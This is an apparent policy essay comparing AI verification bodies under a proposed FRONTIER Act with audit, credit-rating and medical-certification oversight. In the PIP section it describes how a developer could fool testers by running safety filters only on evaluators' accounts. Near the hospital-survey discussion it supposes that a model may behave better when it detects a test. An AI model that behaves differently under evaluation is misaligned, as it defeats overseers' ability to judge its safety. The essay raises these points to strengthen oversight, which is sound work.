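In May 2025 the House passed a tax bill that would have dissolved the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and given the SEC a year to take over its work, according to NYSSCPA's *House Tax Bill Proposes Dismantling of PCAOB, Shifting Oversight to SEC*. The proposal failed in the Senate because the bill could contain only budget measures and the parliamentarian ruled that this wasn't one, as CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee* reported. The proposal would also have ended the fees that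 pay for inspections. Roland (2025), in *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*, reported that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had $100 million in savings to cover a $400 million budget.

The SEC could change the PCAOB without a new law. It replaced all but one of the board's members and appointed as chairman Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent four decades at the accounting firm EY. The board cut its 2026 budget by 9% to $362.1 million and its members' pay by roughly half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). It has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still accept, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* predicted milder inspection results and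 fewer enforcement actions.

The next results were milder. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
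| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Their combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. He also notes that the board dated all four of the previous year's reports the same day, while the dates of the latest four ran from May 21 to July 22, with EY's last. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board or, less likely, the SEC to remove some of the inspectors' findings. He admits that this is speculation, because the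 law keeps the process secret.

The fall in the deficiency rate may also have innocent explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and every firm in the table had already improved the year before. Inspectors choose most audits for their risk, so a change in how they choose could also move the rate. But the rate clearly depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors. The Big Four's rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit deficiency rate drops in 2024 in sign of improvement* (2025), and it is hard to believe that the quality of their audits halved in two years and then tripled in the next three.

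An AI regulator that inspected IVOs could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how it chose work to inspect and how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final report. It would not need to name the findings.

In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis argues that the board should change its inspections to start with a firm's system of quality control and use individual audits to see whether it works. He gives the example of Andersen, where people could know the right answer without the firm acting on it. This is a good argument, and it would apply to IVOs, because a regulator should know whether a biologist's warning can reach the final report. But a system can look excellent on paper, so much depends on how many audit files the inspectors still read. In June 2026 the board also proposed to stop requiring the largest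 firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, which seems odd if the board wants to rely on those controls more.

### Credit ratings and the trouble with competition

Credit-rating agencies are more like IVOs than accountants are, because they make predictions. An agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to default. In 1975 the SEC began officially recognising certain agencies, and many rules for banks, insurers and investment funds came to depend on their grades. Borrowers therefore needed a rating, and since the early 1970s they have usually chosen and paid the agency themselves.

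John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that this payment system had affected the grades. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until 1974. During those years, S&P gave lower grades than Moody's to the same bonds. The difference disappeared after S&P started charging borrowers. S&P raised its grades only where it had the most to gain, on bonds that would bring larger fees or whose borrowers were weaker.

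The worst failure was in rating securities built from thousands of home loans. Moody's gave its highest grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better. The agencies had decades of company defaults to learn from, whereas many of the mortgage securities were new and had never been through a national fall in house prices. An IVO would face the same lack of history with every new model.

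In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn tested whether more competition kept the rating agencies honest. Moody's and S&P had dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn compared how the two older agencies' ratings changed where Fitch gained more and where it gained less.

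Ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse where Fitch gained more market share. Their grades were higher, typically by a tenth to a half of a step on the scale (BBB to BBB+ is one step). The grades were also less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and became worse at predicting which companies would default. One likely reason is that a reputation for accuracy earns money slowly, through future business, so an agency has less reason to turn down a fee today when a competitor may take that business anyway.

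Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang disputed this in 2015. They argued that Fitch had simply grown in industries that differed in other ways, and found that its growth had no effect on ratings once they allowed for those differences. Competition has raised standards in at least one market. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found in 2012 that when S&P began rating insurers, a market A.M. Best had long dominated, it set a higher standard for the same grade. Strong insurers paid for the stricter rating because it set them apart from weaker ones.

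The insurance case suggests that competition among raters helps when the rated companies' customers care how strict the raters are. A family buying life insurance wants the insurer to still exist in 30 years. AI developers' customers have much less at stake in a catastrophe, so IVOs that competed for developers' business would probably behave more like the bond raters in Becker and Milbourn's study. This is a serious problem for Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, and it strengthens the case for assigning IVOs to developers.

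The United States nearly tried this with credit ratings. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign a rating agency to each new mortgage-related security or similar product. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and it did not adopt it. A lottery for IVOs would probably face the same opposition from the companies that now choose.

### How far the comparison goes

Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, and most of the facts they check are in the past. If a company says it has $300 million in a bank account, the auditor can ask the bank to confirm it. An IVO has no comparable way to confirm that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic.

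Accountants have to estimate some things, such as how many customers will never pay their bills, whereas an IVO's verdict is almost entirely an estimate. Even accountants have trouble with estimates, and failures in testing them were among the most common deficiencies at both BDO and Grant Thornton in 2025, according to Ho and Flook.

False accounts also tend to come to light, because a company that has invented its profits eventually runs out of cash, but many frauds are still missed. When Andersen collapsed, its former clients had to hire new auditors, who examined them unusually closely. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the frauds exposed then to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. Among thousands of companies, a third of frauds still gives regulators plenty of cases to learn from each year.

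A regulator of IVOs would have almost no outcomes to judge them by. Suppose IVOs put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year for each of six developers, and the real chance is ten times higher. The first catastrophe would still take about 17 years to arrive on average, and until then every IVO's record would look perfect. Even in accounting, it is hard to judge a single audit by its outcome. Only one of the 312 audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviewed at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The Center represents the audit industry and offers this figure as reassurance, but it also shows why inspectors read the audit files instead of relying on outcomes.

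For this reason, inspection is the part of the accounting system most worth copying. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could find out whether the IVO had run the tests it described, whether anyone had removed a warning from a draft, and whether the evidence supported the conclusion, though they couldn't tell whether 1 in 1,000 was right. With perhaps a dozen reports a year, they could examine every one, so nobody could prepare only the ones that inspectors would read. The FRONTIER Act already requires IVOs to keep the necessary records, but doesn't require anyone to look at them.

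A ban on side business would also work well for IVOs. Suppose an IVO charges a developer $5 million for an assessment and $20 million to build its monitoring system. The IVO would then have to judge its own system, and a harsh report would put the larger contract at risk. The evidence from accounting is less clear than Enron suggests. Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found in 2002 that auditors who sold a client more consulting were no less willing to warn that the client might fail. But an IVO might have only two clients, far fewer than those auditors had. A ban would also do little harm, since developers could buy their monitoring systems from someone else. The Under Secretary could include it in the rules on conflicts of interest.

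Accounting shows the danger of relying on a few large auditors, but not how to avoid it. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of giant firms from five to four. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters that had helped wealthy clients avoid billions of dollars in tax. Prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial if it paid $456 million and changed its behaviour, and many people thought they were afraid of reducing the four firms to three. The accounting board can at least fine a large firm or ban one of its partners while the rest of the firm carries on. Under the FRONTIER Act's revocation rules, a regulator with three IVOs would face the same dilemma as the prosecutors every time it found serious misconduct.

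## What medical certification shows

Private certifiers in medicine must decide whether a device or a hospital is safe enough for patients. This makes their job closer to an IVO's than an accountant's is, since accountants mostly check whether a company has described its past correctly. European governments have relied on private certifiers for medical devices since the 1990s, and the American government has done so for hospitals since 1965.

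### Europe's notified bodies

A company that wants to sell a pacemaker in the European Union hires a notified body rather than applying to a government agency. A notified body is usually a private firm that a member state has designated to certify devices. It audits the company's quality system, which covers everything from buying materials to handling complaints. For the riskiest devices, it also examines the design and the clinical evidence. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the company can sell the device throughout the EU. Makers of most low-risk products, such as ordinary bandages, can declare on their own that the products meet EU requirements.

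The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which can be in any member state. A company that expects a strict certifier in one country can therefore look for a lenient one in another. In 2012 undercover reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph offered notified bodies a fictitious hip implant with dangerous flaws in its paperwork. At least one was willing to approve it.

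National authorities monitor the notified bodies and can suspend, restrict or withdraw a designation. Current European law protects the clients of a body that loses its designation. Their certificates can stay valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the devices are safe and another notified body agrees in writing to take over. The FRONTIER Act has no such rule for developers whose IVO loses its licence.

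### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. PIP had said it would use an approved medical gel, but to save money it filled most of the implants with its own gel made from industrial silicone.

TÜV's auditors visited the factory eight times, always with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before they arrived. The auditors never had an implant tested. They also never inspected the business records, which would probably have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

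French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing. About 300,000 women had received them, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). PIP became insolvent, and a court later sentenced its founder to four years in prison. Women who wanted compensation turned to TÜV.

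Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her breast implants removed and sued TÜV, the notified body, for €40,000 (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. It had to investigate only if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court agreed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017).

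National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because it saw no sign that TÜV had broken its duties, though in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable. In France, a court in Toulon had held in 2013 that TÜV was liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud was discovered.

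An AI developer could fool an IVO in much the same way. For example, the developer might run its filter against biological weapons at full strength only on the accounts the IVO uses for testing. The IVO would then report that the filter worked. To catch this, it would have to open ordinary accounts under false names or compare its results with the logs of real customers. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs enough access to do this but doesn't require them to. The Under Secretary could add unannounced tests to the minimum requirements for assessments, which would be inexpensive and would address the most obvious weakness in TÜV's audits.

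The case is also an argument against the Act's broad immunity for IVOs. When PIP failed, its certifier was one of the few remaining defendants with money. The largest AI developers are much richer than PIP was, but even they couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes. Under the Act, victims couldn't sue an IVO for negligence, so a case like the one in Paris would fail.

### Stricter licences and a long queue

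The EU began to tighten its supervision in 2013 and in 2017 adopted a new Medical Device Regulation that made every notified body apply for designation again. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now examine each applicant alongside the national authority, which makes it harder for one lenient country to let a weak certifier into the whole market. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit without notice at least once every five years. A lead auditor generally can't audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

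About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices in 2012, but only about 20 had qualified under the new rules when those rules began to apply in May 2021. These bodies had to certify new devices and recertify thousands already on sale, because the old certificates would expire. They also had to ask for more clinical evidence than before.

By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024, and notified bodies expected to have issued only about 7,000 new ones by then. Doctors warned that hospitals would lose devices they had used for years, including some that treated newborns with heart defects and that few companies found profitable to make.

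In 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers got the extra time only if they applied for a new certificate by May 2024. The EU has extended the transition several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*.

The number of notified bodies has since recovered to about 50, but manufacturers still complain about high costs and unpredictable certification times, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission proposes reform of the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025) reports. An official evaluation concluded that the new rules had strengthened safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*, though Amand-Eeckhout (2026) notes that it also found that they had delayed patients' access to devices.

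On December 16, 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the system. Certificates currently last at most five years. Under the proposal they would no longer expire, and notified bodies would review devices periodically according to risk (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). A separate draft regulation would harmonise notified bodies' timelines and make their prices more transparent (Reed Smith, *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules*). The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the main proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

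TÜV-Verband, the certifiers' German trade association, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would mean fewer independent checks. Its members earn money from those checks, but the warning is reasonable because a review based on risk works only if somebody has noticed the risk. For more than a decade, nothing in TÜV Rheinland's audits marked PIP as a dangerous client. Notified bodies have also asked for access to the EU's device database to judge risk better, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

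Under one proposed change, which would suit AI well, a manufacturer and its notified body could agree in advance on changes that need no fresh approval. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* points out that people have long discussed this idea for medical devices that use AI. An IVO and a developer could do the same. The developer might be free to change a model's tone or fix its arithmetic, but would have to call the IVO before connecting it to laboratory equipment. This would help the IVO spend its time on changes that matter, though someone would need to check that small permitted changes didn't add up to a large one.

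### Private inspectors for American hospitals

A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet federal safety conditions. It can have a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor to do so. If the accreditor passes it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, treats the hospital as having met the conditions. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit, is by far the largest accreditor.

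The 1965 law that created Medicare gave the Joint Commission its role in accrediting hospitals directly, so CMS couldn't take it away. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) argued that CMS needed more authority. The GAO looked at 157 accredited hospitals where state inspectors had found serious deficiencies between 2000 and 2002. The Joint Commission had missed the problems at 78% of them. Congress ended the special status in 2008, and the Joint Commission now has to apply like its competitors.

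CMS can approve an accreditor for no more than six years at a time. It invites public comments on each application, and it must announce a decision within 210 days of receiving a complete one. The FRONTIER Act has neither a fixed term nor a deadline, and Congress could copy both from Medicare almost word for word.

CMS also checked the accreditors by having state inspectors carry out their own full inspection of a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) shows that in fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 48 of the 99 hospitals they visited. At 42 of those 48, the accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency.

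CMS divides the 42 hospitals where accreditors missed serious problems by all 99 hospitals and reports a "disparity rate" of 42%. Plunkett's *Increased CMS Oversight Puts Pressure on AOs to Spot Problems* gives the 2016 rate as 46%. Dividing by all 99 makes the accreditors look better than they were, because it includes hospitals where state inspectors found nothing serious to miss. Among the 48 hospitals with known problems, the rate was 88%.

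Other features of the measure make the accreditors look worse. An accreditor that caught four out of five serious deficiencies still counted as having failed. A fire door might also have broken after the accreditor left. Nobody counted the deficiencies that accreditors found and states missed, or sent two state teams to the same hospital to see how often they disagreed. The accreditors probably did miss a lot, but some of the gap would exist between any two inspectors. A government that made one IVO repeat another's work should therefore also have some of its own assessments repeated, to learn how much disagreement is normal.

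The gap had other likely causes. CMS (2026) describes accreditors that warned hospitals before a visit or let them choose periods when they would not be inspected. Some hospitals kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them. Several accreditors also sold advice, including mock inspections, to the hospitals they inspected. Several people who commented on this practice worried that an accreditor might overlook problems to show that its advice had worked, or exaggerate them to sell more advice.

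In June 2026 CMS issued a rule to deal with these problems. Accreditors may not run a mock inspection before a hospital's first accreditation or in the 12 months before a renewal (CMS, 2026). The rule also replaces the repeat inspections, which CMS suspended in March 2020, by having officials watch accreditors at work. This is less trouble for hospitals and shows officials how an inspection is done. But accreditors will probably be more careful with an official in the room, and CMS will no longer learn what they miss when no official is watching.

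### Do patients do better in accredited hospitals?

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. The study covered about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, for 15 common illnesses and six kinds of surgery, and adjusted for differences between patients and between hospitals.

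| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and in patients' ratings were statistically significant, and each favored a different group of hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its smaller rivals.

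The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03. Lam and colleagues did not treat it as statistically significant because they had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 to account for making four comparisons. If the difference is real, it means one fewer death for every 250 patients, which would be a worthwhile benefit. The study can't establish whether it is real because the two groups of hospitals were so different. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of the accredited ones, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of that gap.

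Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. The objection has some merit, since inspecting fire doors doesn't affect deaths from pneumonia. A more favourable 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, counted 15 studies that found a positive effect on patients' outcomes and five that found none. However, the favourable results on deaths came from only two accreditation schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of those studies compared hospitals by how well they met the standards, and good hospitals may simply find the standards easier to meet.

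Every hospital in the study by Lam and colleagues had an inspector, which is the study's most important feature for AI policy. The study therefore compares private inspection with public inspection and can't show the effect of either compared with no inspection. The similar results are mildly reassuring about private certifiers, but we would also expect them if neither kind of inspection made much difference to patients.

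Competing accreditors seem to produce similar results too. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by a newer competitor, DNV. DNV visits every year, while the Joint Commission usually visits every three years. The two groups differed significantly on only one of 24 measures, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

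Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, found clearer evidence that hospital staff provide better care while inspectors are present. They studied 1,984 hospitals from three weeks before an unannounced Joint Commission visit to three weeks after it. About 7.0% of patients admitted during the visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.2% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks, and the improvement disappeared after the inspectors left.

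A developer's staff may be more careful during an IVO's assessment, and the model may also behave better when it detects a test. The IVO would learn more from records of what happened when nobody expected a visit than from anything it observed in person.

### When the agency keeps the final decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses private reviewers for some medical devices but doesn't let them approve any. Most new moderate-risk devices reach the American market after the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Since the late 1990s, the maker of an eligible device has been able to pay an FDA-accredited firm to review the application. The firm sends the FDA its recommendation, and the FDA normally decides within 30 days. The programme generally excludes the most dangerous devices.

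This would be a good model for making an IVO's recommendations binding, but FDA staff often repeated much of the private firms' work, which used up a lot of the time the programme was supposed to save. The agency later had to plan how to stop doing this routinely. The Under Secretary would still need technical staff, because an official who can't judge a recommendation must either accept it blindly or do the work again.

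### What AI developers have instead of clinical trials

Medical regulators can compare benefits with risks because they usually have data on both. If 3,000 people take a migraine drug in a trial and none has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions is very likely below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, a trial of this size would have no serious reactions only about 5% of the time. The same trial shows how many patients had fewer migraines. To get equally good evidence that an AI model's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000, a regulator would need 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With six developers and one leading model each, that would take 500 years.

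| Evidence in medicine | Closest equivalent in AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Experiments in which novices attempt a task with and without a model | The chance that anyone completes a real attack |
| A defined use and type of patient | A developer's rules for users | Users with bad intentions ignore the rules |
| Reports of injuries | Reports of incidents, and logs of attempted misuse | Catastrophes to count; any record of what people do with downloaded models |
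| Measured benefits to patients | Sales, surveys and studies of productivity | A comparison with what people would have done without the model |

The most important difference is that medical certification covers a defined use. A notified body certifying a hip implant has to assess what happens when surgeons put it in hips, while an IVO has to consider everything that hundreds of millions of people might ask a model to do. Doctors sometimes use drugs and devices in ways that no regulator has approved, but they rarely do so to kill large numbers of people, which some users of a model might try to do.

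Injury reports eventually exposed PIP. A British government review in 2012 estimated that 15–30% of its implants ruptured within ten years, compared with 10–14% for other brands. People could detect this difference because many thousands of women had the implants and most ruptures weren't life-threatening. If a regulator waited for equivalent evidence about engineered pandemics, it would act too late.

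Medicine has weaker evidence than the comparison suggests, because many devices reach patients without a clinical trial of their own. The FDA cleared a metal hip implant made by DePuy because it resembled earlier devices, and the company recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation. Many AI developers also measure added risk by comparing each new product with the last one, and this method can fail for the same reason.

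AI developers also have some advantages over device makers. An IVO can run the same model thousands of times under slightly different conditions, which no one can do with a patient. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can read logs of how people use it and can repair every copy in an afternoon, whereas each woman who wanted her PIP implants removed needed surgery. The logs could partly replace injury reports. If an IVO counted how often real users got past the filter on biology questions, it would have hundreds of near misses to study without waiting for a disaster. The count would show whether the safeguards were getting better or worse, though not the probability of a catastrophe.

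### Strict licences and too few certifiers

Europe had too many weak certifiers of medical devices, and when it raised its standards, it was left with too few certifiers. The higher standards caused only part of the shortage. The EU also made every certifier requalify and nearly every older device get a new certificate during the same few years, so demand for certifiers rose just as their number fell. It set the manufacturers' deadline without knowing how many certifiers would be ready, and then had to postpone it repeatedly.

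The FRONTIER Act's delayed start would avoid part of this, but Congress should also tie the duty to hire an IVO to the combined capacity of licensed IVOs. Congress could also borrow the condition the EU attached to its extension. Only developers that applied to an IVO by a certain date would be exempt from penalties while they waited.

A shortage of IVOs would also do a different kind of harm in AI. A European manufacturer can't sell a medical device without a certificate, so patients suffer and politicians hear about it quickly. An AI developer could keep releasing models while it waited for an IVO, and the public might never notice that the models hadn't been assessed.

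Europe has a better way to increase the supply of certifiers: it licenses them for part of the work. A notified body's designation lists the kinds of device it may certify, so a firm that understands orthopaedic implants doesn't have to become an expert in pacemakers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO is expected to cover every catastrophic risk, with subcontractors if necessary. If the Under Secretary could license one organisation for cyberattacks and another for biological weapons, specialist groups could qualify without a lower standard for either risk. Each developer would then need several IVOs, and someone would have to add up the risks they found. That is more complicated than hiring one firm, but few organisations could do the whole job well alone.
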